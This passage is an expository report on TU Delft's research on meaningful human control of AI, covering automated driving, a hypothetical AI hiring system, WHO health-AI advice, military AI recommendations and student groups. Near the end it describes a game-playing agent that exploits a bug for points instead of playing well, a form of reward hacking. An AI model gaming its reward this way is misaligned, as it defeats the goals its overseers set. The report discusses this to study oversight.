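- Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

The same rules produce a more troubling result for her neighbour John. He reaches the wreck on autopilot and sees that he ought to help, but tries to accelerate away. The car disables the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer assistance. The legal duty to rescue takes priority over John's wish to go home because it is more distal.

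Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for such cars, and that other rules could give drivers more freedom. But the example exposes a weakness in the scale, because a more distal reason is not always more important. A driver who crosses a solid white line to avoid a child has a very proximal intention that conflicts with a traffic law, and the car should obviously let her. One could reply that protecting life is a more distal reason than the traffic law, but then someone has to decide how laws and values rank against each other. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that the scale cannot settle that ranking.

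### Attempts to measure control

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), the project's own synthesis, describes a method by Simeon Calvert and other project members for scoring the tracing condition. Assessors score each person involved on a six-point scale for four things: whether anyone exerts operational control, whether a human is involved, how well that person understands the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. The assessors keep the highest score that anyone achieved on each item, and the lowest of those four scores is the final result. A dual-mode car scored 5, 4, 2 and 2 out of 5, so its final score was 2.

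This way of combining scores loses part of the tracing condition. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers score 5 for understanding the car and 1 for understanding their responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. The method would record a 5 for both items, although the tracing condition requires the same person to meet both. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry about this situation. A manufacturer may know the limits of its car and shift responsibility to the driver through terms and conditions, while the driver accepts that responsibility and overestimates the car.

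Calvert and Mecacci also tried to express the account mathematically. They simulated a highly automated vehicle that learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing traffic safety against arriving on time. They had to leave out whatever they could not plausibly put into an equation, including how society's values affect the risk people accept.

Daniël Heikoop and colleagues compared the skills drivers have with the tasks they still have to do at each of the industry's levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5. The worst mismatch was around level 3, where the car does all the driving under certain conditions but the human must take over on request. In a focus group, eleven Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is or feels responsible for making sure that buyers understand the assistance systems in their cars. The examiners also thought monitoring an automated system should not be a key task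 for drivers, because it takes extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has.

The experimental results are limited. A questionnaire with 120 participants found little relation between personality and trust in automated driving, apart from a moderate correlation in one group of women. The team planned a large simulator study of how personality affects the way drivers take back control, but the Covid-19 pandemic reduced it to two single-participant trials, in which the lead researchers tested the set-up on themselves. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that they had little feedback from real roads.

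### What Tesla drivers reported

Later work at Delft drew on interviews with 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" system, both of which require constant supervision. The interviewers recruited mainly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen who could use the test version, partly by their safety scores. The participants were therefore probably keener and more careful than most drivers. The interviews were not designed to study meaningful human control.

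Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed 99 of the interviews. They searched for passages where drivers mentioned a driving task close to words about safety or trust, and judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. The car had failed to do so in all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe. One driver felt safe because he kept his foot near the pedal and could quickly override sudden braking. Another was impressed when the car chose a lane that only later proved faster.

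The 13 exceptions are more informative than the perfect match. A driver who complains that the car braked too hard reports both an unmet expectation and a feeling of danger, so the two measures were bound to agree in such cases. The exceptions indicate that people can feel safe in a car that does not track their reasons, either because they trust themselves to correct it or because they assume its choices are better than their own, an assumption that is a poor basis for supervision.

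In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) reused the interviews to examine both conditions. For tracking, they checked whether four safety features had worked as Tesla describes and whether drivers trusted them. Lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring passed both checks in more than 80% of mentions, while emergency braking and collision warnings did less well. For tracing, they found that drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently and varied in confidence, and that it mattered which of the two systems they were using.

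Their test of tracing is weaker than the condition itself. Following Tesla's guidelines, they chose the driver as the accountable person, and they measured "knowledge" by whether drivers stayed alert and kept both hands on the wheel. A driver could do both without knowing when the car is likely to fail. Choosing the driver also assumes the division of responsibility that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had questioned.

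### A taxi with no driver

All these studies examined the driver, and a driverless taxi has none. The passenger cannot take the driver's place, because she chooses the destination but has no part in the driving. That leaves people at the company, and perhaps a remote supervisor.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) treats the remote supervisor as a third agent, alongside the technology and its user, who can influence the vehicle directly or serve as a backup. Whether the supervisor meets the tracing condition depends on the job. A supervisor who sees trouble early and can stop the taxi might meet it, but one who watches many vehicles and receives an alert seconds before a collision would be in much the same position as the Tesla driver and would be able to see less.

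A better candidate is whoever decides where and in what conditions the taxis may run. That person can study the system's limits without time pressure, know that others will hold her responsible, and withdraw the vehicles. But the company has to give her both the knowledge and the responsibility, rather than leave the knowledge to its engineers.

### AiTech

TU Delft launched a broader programme, AiTech, in 2018. The university's *Human control of artificial intelligence* recounts that the computer scientist Inald Lagendijk and Jeroen van den Hoven had asked colleagues across the campus about the AI they used. Most were enthusiastic but not entirely sure how it worked or what would happen if it made an error. Elisa Giaccardi from industrial design and Martijn Wisse from mechanical engineering joined them. The university and four of its faculties provided €2 million to fund eight postdoctoral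 researchers for two years. Each had to define human control for a particular case, find a way to quantify it, and produce a technical application. Lagendijk said he would be delighted with four or five examples of control built into technical systems.

AiTech produced Aizenberg and van den Hoven's paper on human rights and a general attempt to make tracking and tracing usable by engineers. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposed four properties that a system of people and AI should have, and illustrated them with an automated car and an imaginary hiring system. The hiring system is the better test because nobody in it has to react within seconds.

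In the hiring system, job applicants record video answers to the employer's questions. An AI model links their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system automatically lists the applicants who reach the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer receives an explanation. The employer likes the low cost, wants a more diverse workforce, and believes the system is less prone to bias than people are.

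### The four properties applied to hiring

The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Engineers already use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated vehicle can function, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system morally ought to function. For example, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but that does not make it right to use one that way. Designers should consult the people affected, write down these moral limits, and then keep the system within them. Some limits are easy to enforce, such as keeping a drone out of an area using location data. Moral limits are much harder to enforce because people disagree about them, so humans must be able to decide when to depart from them and whether to use AI at all.

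The employer in the example has drawn no such limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention, as relevant reasons, the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in controlling how they present themselves. The system does not account for the applicants' interest, and it may work against the employer's aim because it learned what a good employee looks like from the workforce that the employer wants to diversify. It also has no rule for passing an applicant to a human when her face or voice is unlike those in the training data, for example because she has a stammer or facial paralysis.

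People and AI also need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of the reasons that matter. In a car, the driver and the software must not each assume that the other is in charge. In hiring, everyone has to mean roughly the same thing by competence. An applicant may take "creativity" to mean having original ideas, while the employer means solving customers' problems and the model measures whatever pattern of expressions and words was associated with good reviews at the company. Without explanations, neither the applicant nor the employer can discover the mismatch.

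The next property concerns ability, authority and responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how humans and machines share control:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. (One sentence in the paper reverses the first condition, so that authority should not be smaller than ability, but the rest of the discussion makes clear this is a slip.) AI can have ability and authority, but only humans can have responsibility.

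The employer has full authority to set the pass mark and choose whom to hire. But nobody on its staff can tell whether a score of 70 reflects conscientiousness or good lighting, so its authority exceeds its ability. A manager who signs off on the list without assessing anyone has the same problem. Applicants lack ability too, because they get no feedback that would help them present themselves better.

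The rule should guide design, not serve as an excuse. If responsibility could never exceed ability, the employer might escape blame by saying it did not understand its own software. Königs's argument about negligence applies here because the employer chose to buy a system it could not check. The employer should either become able to assess the scores or stop using them.

The last property requires explicit links between the AI's actions and human decisions. People who make morally important decisions about the system must know they are responsible for them (the forward link), and anyone tracing a bad outcome must be able to readily identify the human decisions that led to it (the backward link). Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend recording all such decisions and giving explanations that connect a job applicant's answers to what the job requires.

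Suppose the system rejects a well-qualified applicant. People chose performance reviews as the measure of a good employee, selected the training interviews and set the pass mark, but no record connects these choices to her rejection, so the backward link is missing. The forward link is probably missing too, because a manager who sees the pass mark as a way to save staff time may not realise that he is turning people down when he sets it. The property as stated would not necessarily help the applicant, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not specify who may inspect the records, and an employer could keep perfect ones without ever showing them to her.

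### How well supported are the properties?

The properties are useful as a checklist because each reveals a different fault in the hiring system and suggests a repair. They came from structured brainstorming by thirteen authors from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design, who started from the tracking and tracing conditions, generated ideas for meeting them, and grouped the ideas into themes. But the authors did not build a system or compare one that had the properties with one that lacked them. The hiring example illustrates the properties but cannot confirm them, because the authors wrote it themselves.

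Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that the four properties are necessary for meaningful human control but not sufficient. They leave open how much of each property is enough, saying it depends on the context. They give little argument that all four are necessary, and the last one may not be. They concede that it may demand more than the original 2018 tracing condition, because it requires links that others can inspect. A small firm whose only engineer fully understands her product and accepts responsibility for it could satisfy the original condition without keeping any records. The last property would be better described as necessary for proving that someone has control.

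AiTech and the driving project now continue in the Centre for Meaningful Human Control, which opened in Delft on 1 October 2024, according to AlgoSoc's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024). The event also marked the release of the first *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, whose six editors include van den Hoven, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and Cavalcante Siebert. One chapter, *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024), continues the work on driving.

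A year later Calvert still found that the concept gave too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems, and that competing interpretations were diverging. He proposed nine principles of his own. One of them, redundancy, is new to the theory and requires a backup in case the people or machines in control fail. He derived the principles by reviewing the literature and comparing related concepts, so they too have yet to be tested in practice.

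Calvert also answers a challenge from Missy Cummings, who argued in 2019 that human control is the wrong goal for some autonomous weapons. Because humans make mistakes and machines outperform them at various tasks, she proposed that authorities certify the machines instead. Calvert replies that certification is a form of human control from a distance. This fits the Delft account, which never required anyone to be near the machine, but it makes the account harder to apply as a test. If a certifier's approval were enough by itself, almost any regulated product would pass. For certification to count as control, the certifier would at least have to meet the tracing condition.

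*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral thesis defended at Delft in June, continues the work on cars. One of its accompanying propositions is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Suryana is probably right, since both conditions for such control come in degrees. But an authority that has to approve or refuse a vehicle needs a minimum level of control, and the Delft researchers have not yet proposed one.

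## TU Delft's AI institutes, policy advice and student groups

Meaningful human control is a small part of TU Delft's work on AI. The university's AI Initiative coordinates AI research, teaching and innovation across all eight faculties. From 2020 it set up a network of 24 AI Labs, few of which study ethics. Van den Hoven founded a separate institute, the Digital Ethics Centre, to bring the Delft approach to companies and governments.

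### The AI Labs

Each lab brings together people who develop AI methods and people who want to use them in another field, such as fluid mechanics or sustainable energy. According to TU Delft, a lab has two directors and four PhD students, and the students get five-year contracts and spend one of those years on teaching. The university needed the extra teachers because it wanted more of its engineers to learn about AI. The original plan was to hire 24 new faculty members and 96 PhD students, according to TU Delft's *AI labs & talent recruitment*.

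The first eight labs opened in 2020. Eight more followed on 28 January 2021, as reported in Research Professional News' *Eight more artificial intelligence laboratories open at Dutch technical university*. The university scheduled the last eight for March 2022 and set aside more than €6 million a year for all 24 labs, or more than €250,000 per lab.

This money was a five-year stimulus. Leiden-Delft-Erasmus' *TU Delft launches new series of TU Delft AI Labs* (2021) explains that the labs were supposed to turn new research areas into mature disciplines, like bioinformatics, and that the same budget would then pay for a new series of 24 labs. On that timetable, funding ended in 2025 for the first labs and in early 2026 for the second group, and will end around March 2027 for the last. It is unclear whether the new series has begun.

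None of the sixteen labs that opened in 2021 and 2022 has "ethics" or "responsible" in its name. The AI DeMoS Lab's subject is probably the closest to ethics. It aims to build AI systems that help citizens deliberate and make informed decisions under uncertainty, which is related to van de Poel's view that people should settle conflicts between values by deliberating. The Hippo DAI Lab works on interpretable methods for analysing public policy, which could help officials explain their decisions. Most of the others work on technical subjects such as materials, sensors and drones.

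TU Delft's wider list of AI institutes, *Delft Institutes*, has fourteen entries. Judging by their names, only three are about ethics or values: AiTech, Design for Values in AI, and a lab on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. Names are a crude measure, because a lab on automated driving may also study safety and responsibility. But a Delft student or researcher who works on AI is much more likely to be applying it than studying who is responsible for what it does.

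### The Digital Ethics Centre

Van den Hoven started the Digital Ethics Centre so that engineers and ethicists could work together on problems that companies and public bodies brought. India Education Diary's *TU Delft has launched the Digital Ethics Centre* lists some of its first questions, including when an algorithm is fair and whether "transparency" means the same thing in the pharmaceutical industry as in recruitment. Another was how to prevent a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

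One early partner, UWV, administers Dutch unemployment and disability benefits and wanted to collect and interpret data about claimants responsibly. The centre also planned to work with banks that wanted to use AI to spot suspicious transactions without violating customers' privacy or treating them unequally. Both cases could easily produce the public accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described, or its commercial equivalent.

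Healthcare has since become the centre's most prominent subject. On 6 March 2025 the centre became a World Health Organization (WHO) Collaborating Centre, the first for the governance of AI for health. WHO has relied on outside institutions since 1949, when its member states decided that it should coordinate existing research institutes instead of creating its own. Over 800 collaborating centres now contribute expertise, research, training and technical advice, according to WHO (2026).

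The Delft centre advises WHO on ethics, law and regulation. According to Computable's *TU Delft wordt officieel ai adviseur van de WHO* (2025), it will also help turn international guidelines into practice. The values hierarchy addresses the same problem, since a hospital cannot work out what to buy from a guideline that just says "transparency". The centre's role is advisory, so it cannot penalise a hospital or software company for ignoring its advice.

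4TU.Health's *TU Delft becomes WHO Collaborating Centre on AI healthcare governance* (2025) cites Dutch research which found that only 2% of AI innovations are used. It attributes this to poor fit with medical practice, reluctant staff, ethical dilemmas and bias. Better design could help with all of these, but wanting hospitals to use more AI is in some tension with judging whether they should. An adviser who shares Aizenberg and van den Hoven's willingness to leave AI out will sometimes have to recommend against using an innovation.

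The centre also takes part in a hospital lab for responsible AI with the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and SAS, an American company that makes data analysis software. Van den Hoven is one of the lab's directors. Delft Digital Ethics Centre's *WHO Designation Ceremony* (2025) describes a second, broader collaboration, the Convergence Centre on Responsible AI in Healthcare, which connects researchers from TU Delft, Erasmus University and the medical centre. Stefan Buijsman, managing director of the Digital Ethics Centre, leads the Convergence Centre with Michel van Genderen of the medical centre and Evert Stamhuis of Erasmus University.

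### The workshop on AI and mental health

On 29 January 2026 the centre held an online workshop for about 30 experts on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Many of them are young, and they often use general-purpose tools that nobody designed or tested for mental health. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) gives the workshop's three main recommendations:

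- Governments, health systems and companies should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, whether or not the tool is meant for mental health.
- Impact assessments and monitoring of AI should include its effects on mental health.
- Developers should design tools for mental health support together with mental health experts and people who have experienced such problems, including young people.

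*Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026), the account from Delft's campus AI centre, Mondai, gives more detail on what to measure. In the short term, researchers could measure symptoms of depression and check whether a chatbot refers users in crisis to a clinician. In the long term, they could check whether people become emotionally dependent on it. Monitoring should also cover wider influences on health, such as social connection. Claudi Bockting, a professor of clinical psychology in Amsterdam, called for independent funding for such tests.

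The decision to include general-purpose tools matters for regulation. Holly Coole of the British medicines and medical devices regulator told the workshop that countries need to agree on when a digital tool counts as a medical device. British regulators consider the manufacturer's stated purpose and marketing, as well as how people use the product. If they considered only the stated purpose, a chatbot that thousands of teenagers used as a therapist could fall outside the rules because its maker had never described it as one.

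These chatbots also make the tracing condition hard to meet. The developer may understand the model but not see itself as a care provider. A clinician would accept responsibility for a patient in crisis but does not know about the conversation. Caroline Figueroa, a medical doctor and assistant professor at Delft, told the workshop that clear accountability and agreed procedures for crisis referrals were urgently needed. The three recommendations do not settle who should be accountable, but the organisers plan to use the discussion for a roadmap addressed to WHO and others.

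WHO is building a consortium of collaborating centres on AI for health across its six regions. Candidate members met at TU Delft on 17–19 March 2026 to agree on priorities and how to work together.

### Van den Hoven's advice on military AI

Van den Hoven contributed to WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health and to a later document on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. He sits on the European Group on Ethics and, according to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, also belongs to WHO's expert group on ethics and AI and advises the Spanish government.

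The commission he joined in 2024 was the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government launched it at an international summit in The Hague in 2023, and HCSS served as its secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The seventeen commissioners included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Missy Cummings, whose criticism of human control Calvert answered. Van den Hoven was one of five commissioners on the drafting committee. The commission published its report in September 2025 and then ended its work.

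The Delft influence is easy to see in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025). Its central idea is that militaries and their suppliers should build ethical and legal compliance into AI systems from the earliest stage of development, and it cites both the Delft work on Design for Values and the 2018 paper on meaningful human control. It makes three main points about human control:

- States should make a legally binding agreement that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons remains under human control.
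- Engineers must build military AI so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators".
- The amount of human oversight a system needs while it is running depends on the task.

The nuclear recommendation is the firmest. France, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all already made some commitment of this kind, so a treaty would mainly make those commitments harder to abandon.

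The principle about operators fits less well with the Delft account, in which the responsible person may be a designer, a commander or someone else. Taken literally, it could leave responsibility with a soldier who received too little training and overestimated the machine, as in the second test case of the 2018 paper. GC REAIM partly guards against this. It describes responsibility as shared among many people over a system's lifetime, and it wants militaries to train operators, map everyone's roles and keep records from the design stage on. It also warns that the speed of AI could turn people into "rubber stampers". But if many people share responsibility, "human operators" is the wrong phrase for them.

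GC REAIM also describes four techniques for designers, which are more specific than most of its recommendations:

- People set the goals and make the morally significant decisions, while the AI system keeps some freedom in how it carries out the task.
- Designers confine the system to a moral operational design domain.
- The system gives operators "defeaters", which are signals or outside evidence that an output may be wrong, so that they can question or override it.
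- The system recognises hard choices, where no option is clearly better, and passes them to a person.

The moral operational design domain comes from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. The idea of defeaters comes from a 2025 paper by Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman, and is a way to deal with opaque systems. Suppose a system identifies a vehicle as a military target and the operator cannot follow the calculation. A warning that the system was trained on a different landscape would give her a reason to doubt the result, so she could exercise some judgement without a full explanation of the model. Someone must still anticipate what could go wrong, and the warning helps her little if she has only seconds to respond. GC REAIM therefore recommends the method only when it is "operationally viable".

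The last technique resembles one of Kozlovski's suggestions for cases in which reasons do not settle the choice. GC REAIM takes it from the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose theory Kozlovski also used. In a military setting, the technique depends on the machine detecting that a choice is morally hard, which may be as difficult as making the choice well.

UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025) summarizes a United Nations event about the commission's report. According to the summary, the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, counts a ban on AI autonomously selecting and engaging targets among the report's red lines. None of the report's five core recommendations contains such a ban, and the only binding agreement they call for concerns nuclear weapons. This difference in emphasis matters because the phrase "meaningful human control" arose from the problem of autonomous targeting.

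### The Hybrid Intelligence Centre

TU Delft is also a partner in the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a ten-year national programme that studies how people and AI can work together. Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that expands human intellect instead of replacing it. The Dutch Research Council funds the programme with €20 million, according to TU Delft's *Kick off Hybrid Intelligence project*. Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam leads it, and the other founding partners are the University of Amsterdam and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. The University of Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to its page *Hybrid Intelligence*.

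Delft's co-applicant was the computer scientist Catholijn Jonker. The council announced the grant in 2019 along with another for a programme on the ethics of socially disruptive technologies. Delft Design for Values (2019) reports that two Delft ethicists, Ibo van de Poel and Sabine Roeser, were co-applicants for the ethics programme, which received €17.9 million. According to TU Delft's *EEMCS active in three new Gravitation programmes* (2019), Jonker has an important role in both programmes.

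The centre divides its research into four parts. The collaborative part deals with how people and AI work together, and the adaptive part with how they cope when the team or its surroundings change. The responsible part builds ethical and legal concerns into a system's design and operation. For the explainable part, VU Amsterdam says that humans and AI agents should be able to explain to each other what is happening, what their goals are and how they could work together. This goes further than most work on explainable AI, which requires explanations only from the machine. It is also close to the compatible representations that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for.

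The planned applications were in healthcare, education and science. The University of Groningen's *Gravitation grant for designing hybrid intelligence* mentions virtual agents and robots that would help children with concentration problems study, or keep children company during long stays on cancer wards. Other agents would help scientists analyse the literature, form hypotheses and design experiments.

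In an explanation quoted by Leiden University (2019), Jonker compared the idea to a shepherd who herds sheep better with a dog. The comparison suits the Delft view of responsibility, because only the shepherd has to answer for what happens to the sheep, even though the dog has abilities the shepherd lacks. It fits supervision less well, because a shepherd can see whether the dog is doing well, while a scientist who receives a summary of 5,000 papers cannot check it without redoing much of the work.

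Progress in AI has also changed the argument for people and AI working together. Van Harmelen told VU Amsterdam that AI was already fairly good at reviewing literature and analysing data but could not yet form new hypotheses or design new experiments. AI systems have since started to do both. If people are needed only for what machines cannot do, the case for hybrid intelligence weakens as machines improve. Meaningful human control is a more durable reason to keep people involved, because someone has to be responsible for the result however capable the machine is.

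### Student groups

Effective Altruism Delft is a student group that is part of an international movement to find the most effective ways to help others. It started while the movement was growing rapidly in the Netherlands. *Improving the world, as effectively as possible*, a September 2022 article in Eindhoven's university magazine Cursor, reports that the number of such groups at Dutch universities had grown from one to eleven in a year.

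Koen van Pelt, a board member of Effective Altruism Delft, described the group's activities in *Humans of TU Delft*, published in the university newspaper Delta. The group was then a little over a year old, and about 40 members had completed its five-week introductory course, which teaches students to compare problems by their scale, how easy they are to solve and how many people already work on them. Van Pelt named AI and engineered pandemics as possible future dangers that few people were working on, although he was more interested in animal welfare himself. The group also advises students on careers, and its discussion evenings cover topics including the risks of AI, according to TU Delft's *Effective Altruism Delft*.

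The Delft AI Safety Initiative works only on AI. It began around the end of 2022. About four months later, one of its five organisers, the computer science student Jan Wehner, gave an interview for the same series, Delta's *Humans of TU Delft*. At the time, the group had 20 to 30 active participants. It ran a course on the fundamentals of AI safety, held weekly discussions and had organised two hackathons, one on how to test whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy.

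Wehner worried mainly that it is hard to give an AI system the right goal. Someone might train an agent to get a high score in a video game, hoping it will learn to play well, but the agent may find a bug that produces points and exploit that instead. Wehner thought the same kind of mistake could be catastrophic in a much more powerful system that was very effective at achieving its goals.

There is little sign of what either group is doing in 2026. Early in the year, the Effective Altruism Forum pages of the Delft AI Safety Initiative and Effective Altruism Delft showed no upcoming events. This is weak evidence that they have stopped, because both also announced events on WhatsApp. Patrik Bartak, a former coordinator of the safety group, now supports a similar group in Amsterdam, according to AI Safety Amsterdam.

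The students' concerns overlap with those of the Delft philosophers more than their vocabulary suggests. Wehner's game-playing agent fails the tracking condition much as the classifier that learned to detect snow instead of wolves does. Both systems respond to something that usually accompanies what people want, and they go wrong when it doesn't. The two groups differ mainly in the consequences they fear. Wehner was thinking of catastrophic harm from advanced systems that do not exist yet, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote about crashes, diagnoses and benefit decisions, where the harm is smaller but there may be nobody to answer for it.

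Van den Hoven has shown some sympathy for the wider worry. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training AI systems for at least six months. "You should not unleash these systems on society without any kind of control," he told the Dutch magazine *De Ingenieur*. One can object to releasing uncontrolled systems without expecting a catastrophe.
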